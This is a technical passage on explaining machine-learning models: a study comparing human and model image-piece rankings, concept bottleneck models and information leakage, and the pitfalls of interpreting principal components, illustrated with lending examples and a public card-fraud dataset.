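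### Do people choose better pieces?

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, tested whether people who know which parts of an image belong together also know which parts matter. They took 300 photographs from 50 familiar classes and cut each photograph into 50 superpixels. Online workers saw a photograph with its label and clicked on the pieces that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The researchers merged five such rankings per photograph into one. They also ranked the pieces by their SHAP attributions for each of three networks, Inception, VGG and a version of ResNet.

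Other workers then tried to guess the object while the pieces appeared one at a time, in one of the four orders. With at most five pieces visible, they recognised 62 of the 300 photographs in ResNet's order, 33 in the human order, 21 in Inception's and 16 in VGG's. Zytek and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the pieces people selected were not necessarily more helpful than those a model selected.

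ResNet's advantage was modest. On the easy photographs, workers needed 8.7 pieces on average in ResNet's order and 9.6 in the human order. On the difficult ones, they needed 14.3 and 14.6. By the end of the game, the human order had led to the fewest correct guesses (217) and VGG's order to the most (244), although VGG's top pieces had the least in common with the pieces people chose.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to context. For a kimono, people clicked on the garment, while the networks also favoured the faces and hands of the women wearing it. A patch of patterned cloth could be a curtain, but seeing a face as well narrows the possibilities. However, the workers already knew the answer and had not been asked to pick regions that would help someone else guess it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might have changed the workers' choices.

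The study measures how well pieces help people recognise an object, not how well they help people understand a network. It still matters for explanations, because the patches that look sensible may not be the informative ones. If a designer restricted explanations to the pieces people find natural, the kimono explanation would leave out the faces, making it tidier but less accurate about what the network used.

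### Concepts that a network learns

A patch has a location but no name, and the reader still has to work out which of its properties counted. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a model that uses the properties themselves. Their self-explaining neural network calculates its score as

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

where x is the image, hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is the weight of that concept for this image. If "diagonal stroke" is present to a degree of 0.9 and has a weight of 2, it adds 1.8 to the score for a 7. With fixed weights and with pixels in place of concepts, this would be the ordinary linear model.

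A separate neural network produces the weights, which can differ from image to image. This makes the model powerful, but without any restriction, the weights could determine the score by themselves. The network could compute any score, divide it by the value of some concept, and use the result as that concept's weight, regardless of what the concept means.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training that pushes the model towards

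∇f(x) ≈ θ(x)ᵀ J(x)

The left side describes how the score changes when the pixels change slightly. On the right, J(x) describes how the concepts change with the pixels, and θ(x) converts this into a change in the score. When the two sides agree, a slightly altered image gets a different score because its concepts have changed, while the weights stay almost constant. The model then behaves like a linear model near each image.

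The concepts can come from experts, but in the experiments the network learned them. A second network had to reconstruct the image from the concept values, which forced the concepts to keep the relevant information, and a penalty kept the number of active concepts small. To make the concepts understandable, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed the training images in which each one was strongest. On MNIST, they associate concept 3, whose images were mostly 7s, with diagonal strokes. The images for concept 4 were stylised 2s.

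However, nothing in the training tied concept 3 to diagonal strokes. A person chose that name after looking at the examples, and another person could have chosen "looks like a 7". The explanation would then be circular, since the model would be classifying the digit as a 7 because it looks like a 7.

### Concepts with names from the start

*Concept bottleneck models* avoid this by starting with named concepts. People label every training image with concepts, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized" for birds. One part of the model learns to predict these labels from the pixels, and another predicts the species from the concept values alone.

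The design also lets people correct the model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The model replaces its estimate for that concept and updates its prediction, whereas a radiologist could not pass on the same knowledge by editing pixels.

Concept features such as "black wings" are easy to interpret if the unit with that label measures only black wings. The feature then refers to the same thing in every photograph, its scale runs from absent to present, and it is easy to imagine two birds that differ in their wings and in little else.

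### How a concept comes to carry other information

A bottleneck model might have to distinguish crows from male blackbirds using only one concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true value is always 1 and the model should do no better than guess. But the concept's unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and if both parts of the model learn together, training favors any number that helps predict the species. The unit might output about 0.98 for crows and 0.90 for blackbirds.

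When checked, the unit detects black wings in every photograph, but the second part of the model can still separate the two species perfectly with a threshold of 0.94. The explanation "crow, because of black wings" then refers to a property that both birds share, while the information that distinguished them, perhaps size or beak colour, is encoded in small differences in the unit's output.

Researchers call this *leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga describes two forms of it in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's version of it and Y the correct answer to the task, then task leakage means

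I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

With equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, the right side is zero, because the true value contains no information about the species, and the left side is one bit, because the model's value is enough to identify the species. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept Cⱼ in place of Y. For instance, it would occur if the model's value for "black wings" predicted beak colour better than the true value does.

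*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses an artificial task with two concepts, in which the answer is yes if at least one is present. Leakage shows up as extra structure in the values of a concept unit. This makes sense because when the first concept is absent, the answer depends entirely on the second, and a slight shift in the first unit's value can help the model predict the answer by indicating whether the second concept is present.

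*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts. For the two birds this is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. The paper also warns that correcting a leaky model can make it worse. If an expert sees that a blackbird's wings are definitely black and changes 0.90 to 1, the model will call the bird a crow.

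In an experiment with automatically discovered concepts, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared the leakage of four kinds of model. Both columns show how much more information the predicted concepts carried than their true values, on average:

| Model | Leakage about the task | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
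| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run per model, so the small gap between the second and third rows may not mean much. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this extra room may make such models harder to interpret than standard ones, even though they were designed to ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

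The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept values may match the concepts they are named after, but they don't explain the prediction. A low leakage score is therefore of little use unless the model also uses its concepts to make the prediction.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part of the model stops much of the leakage. In the example, both birds would get a 1 and the model would again have to guess. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this loss of accuracy too great, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will have difficulty recognising reptiles. In tests on a collection of bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than others when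 they had fewer concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends *benign leakage*, in which the model uses extra information but still responds properly to corrections. Training can encourage this by also penalising the model's errors when all its concepts have their true values. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are insufficient, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

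The case for accuracy is convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that critics seldom define the interpretability that leakage is said to destroy, and that researchers usually rely on three substitutes: the accuracy of the predictions, the accuracy of the concepts and the effect of corrections. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the defence of leakage, since a model could do well on all three even if people couldn't predict its answers from its concept values.

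The claim that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete is less convincing. A leak-free model that confuses crows with blackbirds does so because it only has information about their wings, and that is a sufficient explanation. The leaky model identifies the species correctly, but the explanation it provides cannot be the real reason for its prediction.

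Some designers add unnamed units to the bottleneck to carry information the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as another route for leakage, but it can show readers how much of a prediction the named concepts don't explain. If the second part of the model is linear and nothing leaks into the named units, an explanation might read "black wings: 0.1, unnamed units: 2.3". The reader still wouldn't know why the model chose "crow", but would know that the wings had little to do with it.

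## What does a coefficient on a principal component mean?

The columns of a lender's table are readable features, unlike single pixels. PCA replaces these columns with principal components, and people often keep only the first few components because the original columns overlap or are too numerous. Like the unnamed units in some concept bottlenecks, the new columns carry information that nobody has a word for. With two variables, one can work through the whole method by hand.

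### Income and debt as two components

Suppose a lender's applicants have an average income of $50,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $20,000. Their average debt is $15,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. Applicants who earn more tend to owe more, and the correlation between income and debt is 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

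*Configural Analysis in Component Space* sets out the usual steps. The first is to standardise each variable, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. An applicant with an income of 60,000 dollars and a debt of 30,000 then has the values 0.5 and 1.5. The second step is to compute the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each variable on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For standardised variables the variances are 1 and the covariances are simply correlations:

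| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.8 |
| Debt | 0.8 | 1 |

The third step is to find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2). The stretching factors, 1.8 and 0.2, are the eigenvalues. Dividing each direction by √2 gives it a length of 1, and the two components are

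component 1 = (income + debt) / √2, with variance 1.8

component 2 = (income − debt) / √2, with variance 0.2

where income and debt stand for the standardised values. The weights, 0.71 or −0.71, are called *loadings*.

It is easy to check that the eigenvalues are variances. For any weights a and b with a² + b² = 1, the variance of a × income + b × debt is

a² + b² + 2 × 0.8 × ab = 1 + 1.6ab

The variance reaches its maximum of 1.8 when a = b and its minimum of 0.2 when a = −b. PCA takes the direction with the most variance as component 1, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The total variance is still 2, so component 1 holds 90% of it. A lender who wanted one column instead of two would keep component 1.

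### One more unit of component 1

Suppose the lender keeps both components and fits this model:

score = 600 + 20 × component 1 + 40 × component 2

If component 2 stays the same, one more unit of component 1 raises standardised income and standardised debt by 0.71 each, which is about $14,100 more income and $7,100 more debt. The coefficient of 20 therefore means that an applicant with that much more income and debt than another scores 20 points higher.

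This reading is correct, but it answers a question few applicants would ask. A $20,000 raise with no change in debt increases both components by 0.71, so neither coefficient alone gives the effect of the raise. To find that effect, we have to convert the component coefficients back into coefficients for the variables.

A reader can get some sense of the components when there are only two variables. Component 1 is roughly the size of a person's finances, and component 2 is how much they earn relative to what they owe. Experts can sometimes name the components of larger tables too. But when a table has 28 variables, a one-unit increase in a component can mean 28 simultaneous changes, each with its own size and direction.

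Components have one advantage over ordinary columns such as income and debt, which rarely change alone. Components are uncorrelated by construction, so it is not hard to find applicants who differ a lot in component 1 and very little in component 2. But the component that changes alone is itself a mixture of income and debt.

### A coefficient without a unit

Income and debt are both in dollars, but if the table also included age and late payments, a component would add up dollars, years and payments, which makes sense only because standardising has removed the units.

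Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, objects to PCA partly for this reason. Doctors need to tell a patient how much one more kilogram of body weight raises the risk of heart disease. Salih thinks standardising already prevents this, which seems too strong, since dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation in kilograms recovers the effect of one kilogram. But a component made of weight, blood pressure and age has no unit of its own. Salih also points out that PCA spreads each variable's contribution over several components, and concludes that PCA may be a poor choice in medicine when explanation matters more than performance.

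The units can also affect the components themselves, because not everyone standardises first. The PCA function in scikit-learn centres the data but does not scale it. If the lender used it on the raw columns, with income in thousands of dollars, the loadings of component 1 would depend on how the lender had recorded debt:

| Preparation | Loading of income | Loading of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in thousands of dollars, not scaled | 0.92 | 0.40 |
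| Debt in hundreds of dollars, not scaled | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Both variables standardised | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recording debt in hundreds instead of thousands makes its numbers ten times larger and its variance a hundred times larger, so component 1 then consists almost entirely of debt. In an ordinary linear model, the same change would only divide debt's coefficient by ten. *Seven confluence principles*, a comparison of methods for assigning electric charges to atoms, notes that standardising the variables avoids this problem because correlations do not depend on units.

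Another option in scikit-learn, called whitening, rescales every component to a variance of 1. In the lender's model, this would change the coefficient of component 1 from 20 to about 27 and the coefficient of component 2 from 40 to about 18. A reader who compared the coefficients would now think component 1 mattered more, but the scores and attributions would stay the same. The applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $30,000 gets +28 points from component 1 and −28 from component 2 either way.

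### Signs that flip and components that rotate

If a direction is an eigenvector, so is the opposite direction. PCA could just as well have produced −(income + debt)/√2 as component 1, with the same variance of 1.8. The model would then have a coefficient of −20 instead of 20 and give every applicant the same score as before.

When someone on a mailing list compared PCA results from scikit-learn and the Excel add-in XLSTAT, Lemaître (2020), in *Comparing Scikit and Xlstat for PCA analysis*, replied that the sign of a component depends on the solver and doesn't matter so much. He is right about predictions, but a person who has learned that a high value of component 1 is good for the score will draw the wrong conclusion if a change of software flips the sign. A developer can prevent this with a convention, such as always making the largest loading positive.

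Rotation is harder to fix. If two eigenvalues are equal, the data vary equally in every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid components. Eigenvalues in real data are almost never exactly equal, but they can be so close that the pair PCA returns depends on chance.

Suppose components 4 and 5 of some larger table have nearly the same variance, and that a model gives component 4 a coefficient of 10 and component 5 a coefficient of zero. A year later, the developers run PCA on new data and get

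new component 4 = 0.8 × old component 4 + 0.6 × old component 5

new component 5 = −0.6 × old component 4 + 0.8 × old component 5

A model that makes exactly the same predictions for the same applicants now has coefficients of 8 and −6. Component 5, which used to be irrelevant, seems to have become important.

Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, worked out when this is a danger. They compared a statistical model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues differ with a simpler one in which they are equal, using a criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, the simpler model scores better whenever the second eigenvalue is less than 21% below the first. All but one of the classic datasets they checked had at least one pair of eigenvalues that was too close by this criterion. The affected pairs included some of the largest eigenvalues, whose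 components are the ones scientists usually interpret.

The criterion tends to favour simple models, as Szwagier and Pennec acknowledge, but other criteria still gave thresholds of about 10% to 20%. The threshold also shrinks as the sample grows. A company can avoid the problem by keeping the old loadings when it retrains the model, so that "component 4" remains the same weighted sum. However, the old components may be correlated in the new data and may no longer capture the most variance.

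### Low variance does not mean low importance

PCA does not use the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. One applicant might earn 60,000 dollars and owe 10,000, while another earns 40,000 and owes 20,000. Both have a value of zero on component 1, because the first applicant's higher income cancels out the lower debt. A lender who kept only component 1, which explains 90% of the variance, would have to give them the same score.

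In the extreme case where the risk of default depends only on standardised debt minus standardised income, component 2 would determine the risk completely and component 1 would be uncorrelated with it. A component's share of variance describes how much applicants differ along it, and applicants can differ greatly in ways unrelated to repaying a loan.

### Twenty-eight components of card payments

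The best-known real case is a public dataset of European card payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Popova and Gardi, 2025) calls it the most widely used dataset for research on card fraud. It covers 284,807 transactions from two days in September 2013, 492 of them fraudulent (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015, *creditcard*). For each transaction, it gives the amount, the time since the first transaction, and 28 principal components, V1 to V28. The publishers withheld the original variables for confidentiality, so outsiders don't know the loadings or which variables went into the components.

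Many researchers have nevertheless applied SHAP to models of these data. In *Enhancing credit card fraud detection with a hybrid approach*, Gamal, Younis and Makram (2026) built two ensembles, one that included neural networks and one that used only trees. They ranked features by their average absolute SHAP attribution. In both models, V12 and V14 came first with 0.08 each, which is presumably eight percentage points of predicted fraud probability. V17, V11, V4, V16, V3 and V10 followed in that order in both, and the transaction amount had little importance.

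*Interpretable Ensemble Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) and Awad, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence to interpret supervised ensemble learning models*, give rankings for other models of the same data:

| Study | Model | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|---|
| Gamal and colleagues | Neural networks and trees | V12, V14, V17, V11, V4 |
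| Gamal and colleagues | Trees only | V14, V12, V17, V11, V4 |
| *Interpretable Ensemble Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* | XGBoost (boosted trees) | V14, V12, V10 |
| Awad and colleagues | LightGBM (boosted trees) | V4, V14, V8, V18 |
| Awad and colleagues | Random forest | V1, Time |

V14 ranks first or second in every model except the random forest. That exception may be a plotting error, since Time and V1 are the first two columns of the file.

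The rankings confirm that variance is a poor guide to importance. V1 has about four times the variance of V14, yet it is among the top features in only one list. Keeping only the first ten components, a common way to use PCA, would have discarded both V12 and V14.

Rotation may be an issue here as well. In the published file, V12 and V13 have standard deviations of 0.999 and 0.995, so their variances differ by 0.8%, which is below the threshold of about 1.9% that Szwagier and Pennec's formula gives for a sample of this size. By that standard, V12, one of the two most important features in Gamal and colleagues' models, is an arbitrary direction, and a different two days of payments might have mixed it with V13. The formula assumes normally distributed data, which card payments are not, so this is only a rough indication.

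The rankings also may not describe real fraud well. Gamal and colleagues tested their models on 56,841 frauds, although the dataset has only 492. The rest were artificial cases made with SMOTE, a method that interpolates between known cases. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, warn that if researchers add such cases before separating the test data from the training data, near-copies of the training cases end up in the test. When they deliberately made this mistake, a very simple neural network appeared to catch 99.9% of frauds.

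### What an investigator could do with V14

A bank investigator might receive an alert for a payment, with the explanation that V14 was −8 and contributed most to the suspicion. The investigator has to decide whether to block the card, call the customer or look into the merchant. If V14 were the distance from the customer's home, the investigator would naturally ask whether the customer was travelling. As it is, the explanation gives no reason to choose one of these steps over the others. The investigator can interpret only the amount and the time, and the amount contributed little to the suspicion.

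Features with names are more useful for this kind of work. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), the SHAP ranking put transaction amount first (0.412), followed by transaction frequency (0.287), change of location (0.198) and hour (0.103). Each participant reviewed the explanations for 20 flagged transactions, and the average rating was 4.3 out of 5. The participants particularly valued that the attributions gave them wording for audit findings. A component label such as "V14" probably would not give them that. However, the ratings measure satisfaction rather than better decisions, and nobody rated explanations made of components for comparison.

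Some researchers guess what the components mean. Awad and colleagues suggest that high values of V4 could indicate risky types of merchant or abnormally frequent transactions, that low values of V14 could reflect a sudden drop in a customer's activity, and that V1 may relate to small test payments. Fraud experts do look for all of these, but nothing in the public data connects them to those particular columns. The same explanations would sound equally plausible if they were matched to the components differently.

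A feature without a meaning also makes mistakes harder to notice. *Interpretable Ensemble Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* interprets the random forest's LIME explanation as linking fraud to V14 values above 0.11, but the same model's SHAP explanation as linking fraud to low values. For XGBoost, it again associates fraud with high values. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a complicated model can respond to the same feature in opposite ways in different transactions. But if the feature had been the number of late payments, the paper would have had to explain why both more and fewer of them raise the risk.

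Using a more readable model doesn't solve this. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) fits the same data with a model that mainly adds up one learned curve per feature. The curve for V14 shows at which values the score rises, but we don't know what V14 measures.

The same problem can affect only part of a model. Sontag's *Lecture 18*, from an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, shows a decision tree that predicts whether patients with a type of blood cancer will die within two years. The first split uses a cell marker called CD319 and the second uses a blood protein. On one branch, the third is "KPCA Component 9 <= 0.3996", where KPCA is a nonlinear variant of PCA. A doctor could follow the path down to that split but couldn't interpret it.

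The CD319 split surprised Sontag, so he asked a clinical collaborator about it, and they concluded that it was reasonable. Three months later, with a new release of the data, CD319 was no longer among the top predictors. The model had mostly been using whether the CD319 value was missing, which was related to the outcome because of a flaw in the data. Having a named feature didn't prevent the first wrong conclusion, but people could ask about it, and its disappearance from the top predictors was a clear sign of a problem. The disappearance of component 9 would have been less suspicious, because rerunning PCA on new data can change component 9 anyway.

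### Rankings for developers and components as a disguise

*Interpretable Ensemble Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* acknowledges that the components' meanings are unavailable, but argues that SHAP and LIME can still be used to compare their importance. This is a fair defence for developers, because a developer who sees that a model relies on V14 can check whether that column arrives correctly every day and whether its distribution has shifted since training. *Configural Analysis in Component Space* likewise notes that components need no interpretation if they are only used as input to another statistical method.

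Developers can also use a ranking to prune the model. The same 2025 article cites a study in which models trained on the 15 features with the highest SHAP ranks did about as well as models trained on all of them, and sometimes better. *Unsupervised feature selection and class labeling for credit card fraud* (2025) used SHAP rankings to choose features before a program assigned fraud labels to unlabelled transactions, and the labels improved. These uses need a reasonably stable ranking, at least near the top. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used credit data with named variables, the amount of credit ranked first in 96 of 100 retrained models and second in the other four, while the variables in the middle changed rank. With components, the developer must also ensure the retrained models use the same loadings.

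Some other claims go too far. Gamal and colleagues advise organisations to concentrate their monitoring and feature engineering on V12, V14 and V17. But no other bank has the same V14, because running PCA on its own records would make the 14th component a different mixture of different variables. Gamal and colleagues also write that their explanations support regulatory compliance, which seems doubtful if the people who receive them cannot tell what the features are. Hayat and Magnier recommend building new features from products and powers of the components, and expect simple models with such features to remain interpretable. But a product of V3 and V7 would be even harder to interpret than either component alone.

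The dataset's publishers used PCA to hide the original variables, and without that protection there might have been no public data. The makers of a more recent fraud dataset did the same. *A deployment-derived online banking fraud detection inference-log dataset* reports that the developers had computed readable features, including a balance difference that had a correlation of 0.38 with fraud. Those features are not in the published file, and users cannot recover them from the components.

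Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, argues that it makes no difference to detection whether a field represents a home address or V1, as long as fraudulent transactions stand apart from the others. Banks could then warn each other about suspicious patterns without revealing their customers' data. This argument is convincing for detection, but the system is meant to flag transactions for scrutiny, and whoever reviews them will want to know what was unusual about them. A bank can look that up if it keeps its own loadings and original records, but a researcher with only the public file cannot. Hayat and Magnier fault an earlier study for claiming to reconstruct the original data from the components alone.

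## Can an explanation in components be translated back to the original variables?

For a linear model the answer is yes. Suppose the lender predicts a risk score, on which 0 is average and higher is worse, from the two components of income and debt:

risk = 1 × component 1 − 2 × component 2

Component 1 is (income + debt)/√2 and component 2 is (income − debt)/√2, where income and debt again stand for the standardised values. Substituting these and collecting the terms gives

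risk = −0.71 × income + 2.12 × debt

Income has a loading of 0.71 on both components, so its coefficient is 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × (−2) = −0.71. Debt has loadings of 0.71 and −0.71, which gives 0.71 × 1 + (−0.71) × (−2) = 2.12. The general rule is

β = Wγ

where γ lists the component coefficients, W is the table of loadings (one row per variable, one column per component) and β lists the coefficients of the original variables. Income ends up with a negative coefficient even though component 1 has a positive coefficient and weighs both variables positively.

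Dividing by the standard deviations also puts the effects in the original units. An extra $1,000 of debt adds 0.21 to the risk score, and an extra $1,000 of income subtracts 0.035. Each variable's contribution is spread over several components, which is why Salih objects to translating them back, but in a linear model the parts can simply be added up.

The translation also solves the problem of flipped signs and rotated components. If a change of software reverses component 1, its loadings and its coefficient both change sign, so their products stay the same. Rotating two components does not change β either, as long as the model keeps both. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used the rule to explain estimates of Singapore's current GDP growth from about 70 variables. He reran PCA for each quarter, fitted a linear model to the components and converted its coefficients back. He then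 ranked the variables by averaging the converted coefficients over the quarters. Averaging the component coefficients would not have made sense, because the components can change from quarter to quarter.

### One prediction, two explanations

Take an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both variables, with an income of $70,000 and a debt of $25,000. Component 1 is then 1.41 and component 2 is zero. Multiplying each value by its coefficient gives two sets of attributions:

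| Explained in | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Component 1: +1.41, component 2: 0 | 1.41 |
| Original variables | Income: −0.71, debt: +2.12 | 1.41 |

According to the first row, the risk is above average because the applicant's income and debt are large overall, and the balance between them contributed nothing. According to the second, debt raised the risk a lot and income offset a third of the increase. Both rows describe the model correctly, but the applicant could learn only from the second that paying off debt would lower the risk.

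The figures in the second row are Shapley values that ignore the correlation between income and debt. The version that respects the correlation gives +0.42 for income and +0.99 for debt, if the relationship between them is linear. Income gets a positive attribution despite its negative coefficient because a high income predicts a high debt. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value "underdetermined" if the researcher doesn't specify the version. For the components in this example, both versions give 1.41 and 0 because the components are uncorrelated.

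### Dropping a component

Since component 2 varies so little, the lender might drop it. If the lender fits the model by ordinary least squares, the coefficient of component 1 stays at 1, again because the components are uncorrelated. The translation then gives

risk = 0.71 × income + 0.71 × debt

The coefficient of income has changed sign, so a higher income now appears to make default more likely. The new model's coefficients are exact, but a model with only component 1 must give income and debt the same coefficient, whatever the records show. Here that coefficient is 0.71, the average of −0.71 and 2.12.

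The applicant from the table still gets a score of 1.41, since their component 2 was zero. But someone with an income of $70,000 and a debt of $5,000 gets −2.83 from the full model and 0 from the reduced one.

Dropping a component can be reasonable. When income and debt mostly rise together, the records contain little information about their separate effects. Component 2 has a ninth of the variance of component 1, so the standard error of its coefficient is three times as large. A lender with few records may reasonably prefer a cruder model with steadier coefficients.

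A reader could mistake "income: +0.71" for a finding about income alone, but after components are dropped, a coefficient partly reflects which variables tend to move together. Attolico writes that projecting the coefficients back does not alter their fundamental meaning, but this is true only of the arithmetic. Attolico also calculates confidence intervals by refitting the models to resampled data. These intervals don't reveal the problem, because every refitted model that drops component 2 has equal coefficients for income and debt. Anyone who publishes translated coefficients should therefore also say how many components the model kept.

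### A split on a weighted sum

A decision tree has no coefficients to translate. Suppose its first split refuses applicants whose component 1 is above 1. In dollars, the condition is

income + 2 × debt > 108,300

An applicant who earns $50,000 fails this test if their debt is above about $29,100, and one who earns $90,000 fails if their debt is above about $9,100. The test can't be restated as a condition on debt alone or income alone. The condition is readable with two variables, but in a larger table, an explanation that follows three splits would contain three long sums.

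One could leave out the small terms. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) does this with ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. In its direct approach, ILASP learns rules about components, and the explanation then replaces the components with a small set of original variables. The indirect approach uses the loadings to select original variables first, so ILASP learns rules about those variables and the rules need no translation. However, a variable with a large loading matters to the component but may not matter to the outcome.

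Naming only the variables with the largest loadings can leave out too much, because small loadings add up. For example, a component might have four loadings of 0.34 and 24 of 0.15. For a person one standard deviation above average on every variable, the four large loadings contribute about 1.4 to the component's value and the 24 small ones contribute 3.6. An explanation that named only the four variables would omit most of the reason for this person's high value.

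### Why loadings cannot convert attributions

Changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit in the example from *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), does not affect Shapley values. PCA is different because it mixes the variables instead of rescaling each one.

Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Pyreal, software that translates explanations back to the original variables where it can. For instance, if a model needs a separate yes-or-no column for each neighbourhood, Pyreal adds up the columns' attributions to get one for "neighbourhood". However, they warn that it may be impossible to reverse a step that aggregates features. PCA is such a step, because each component combines several variables. Translating a component's attribution back would mean dividing it among those variables, and a single number doesn't show how.

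Dividing each component's effect among the original variables in proportion to their loadings can give wrong values. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* and consider it an approximation. For the applicant in the table, it would split component 1's effect of 1.41 equally between income and debt, and component 2's effect of zero would add nothing. Each variable would get +0.71, but the correct figures are −0.71 for income and +2.12 for debt.

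In the example, income gets the wrong sign even though both components are kept and W is invertible. The error therefore has a different cause from the two that Nguyen and colleagues give for the inaccuracy, which are the variance that PCA discards and the possibility that W is not invertible. The sign is wrong because −1.41 from income and +1.41 from debt cancel out in component 2, leaving it with an attribution of zero. The reduced model, which ignores component 2, gives this applicant the same component attributions of 1.41 and 0, but for that model +0.71 each for income and debt is correct. No rule that uses only the component attributions and the loadings can therefore be right for both models.

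With a linear model one can go back to γ and start again. A nonlinear model has no fixed γ, and even two applicants scored by the same model can show the problem. Suppose that

risk = component 1 × component 2 = (income² − debt²) / 2

and compare an applicant who is exactly average with one who is two standard deviations above average on both variables. Both get a risk of zero, and both components get an attribution of zero in each case. Yet the Shapley values of the original variables, calculated without regard to their correlation, are −0.5 for income and +0.5 for debt in the first case and +1.5 and −1.5 in the second.

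Gradients are an exception. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the chain rule converts the slopes for the components into slopes for the original variables:

slopes for the variables = W × slopes for the components

The formula β = Wγ also applies near a single case. The translation is exact, but it describes the effect of small changes, whereas Shapley values describe the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction.

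### Explaining the whole pipeline

It is better to treat everything between the original variables and the output as one model:

h(x) = g(Wᵀx)

SHAP and LIME can treat PCA and the model as a single function, g(Wᵀx), where x is the list of standardised variables, Wᵀx computes the components and g is the model that uses them. Either method can then change a variable such as income or debt, recompute the components, run g and record the result.

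Nguyen and colleagues worry that altering the inputs would also alter the PCA. This happens only if someone recomputes the components' directions from the altered data, and a model in use should keep its stored loadings. They propose making PCA the first layer of a neural network, with the loadings as its initial weights, so that explanation methods can start from the original inputs. They train the other layers first and then the whole network. If the first layer stays fixed, the model computes the same function as PCA followed by a network, and the advantage is mainly convenience. If training changes the first layer, it no longer performs PCA, but the attributions still refer to the original variables.

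*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) presents a method for explaining chains of models, such as a lending model that uses another company's credit score as an input. The method passes attributions back from each model to the one before it, keeping their total the same at every stage. It works for linear models, trees and neural networks, so it could also handle a PCA step.

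The whole-pipeline approach works even without loadings. Kernel PCA, the nonlinear variant that produced "KPCA Component 9" in Sontag's blood cancer tree, computes a component from a case's similarity to each training case, so there is no W to multiply by. *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026) applies SHAP to this whole computation for radio observations of the galaxy NGC 1068. The original variables are the strengths of spectral lines from different molecules, and the SHAP values show how much each line contributed to a component at each position in the image. The same procedure might have shown a doctor which measurements put a patient below 0.3996 on component 9.

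*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) explains a different output, the reconstruction error. A lender can detect unusual cases by reducing each case to a few components, reconstructing the original variables from them and measuring the error. The variable with the largest error isn't always the unusual one. If the lender keeps only component 1, the reconstruction gives income and debt the same value, halfway between the two, so their errors are always equal. An applicant with an average income and a debt three standard deviations above average has a squared error of 2.25 on each.

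Takeishi instead calculated Shapley values for the total error, using the version that accounts for correlations between the variables. Sarpong and Commey describe this version as intractable except in special cases, but PCA is one of those cases if the data follow a normal distribution. Takeishi tested the method on a dataset of cars with 11 variables. In each of 957 trials, he changed one variable for one car to its highest value in the test data. In one trial he altered a car's weight, but engine size had the largest raw error. Over all the trials, the Shapley values identified the altered variable better than the raw errors did.

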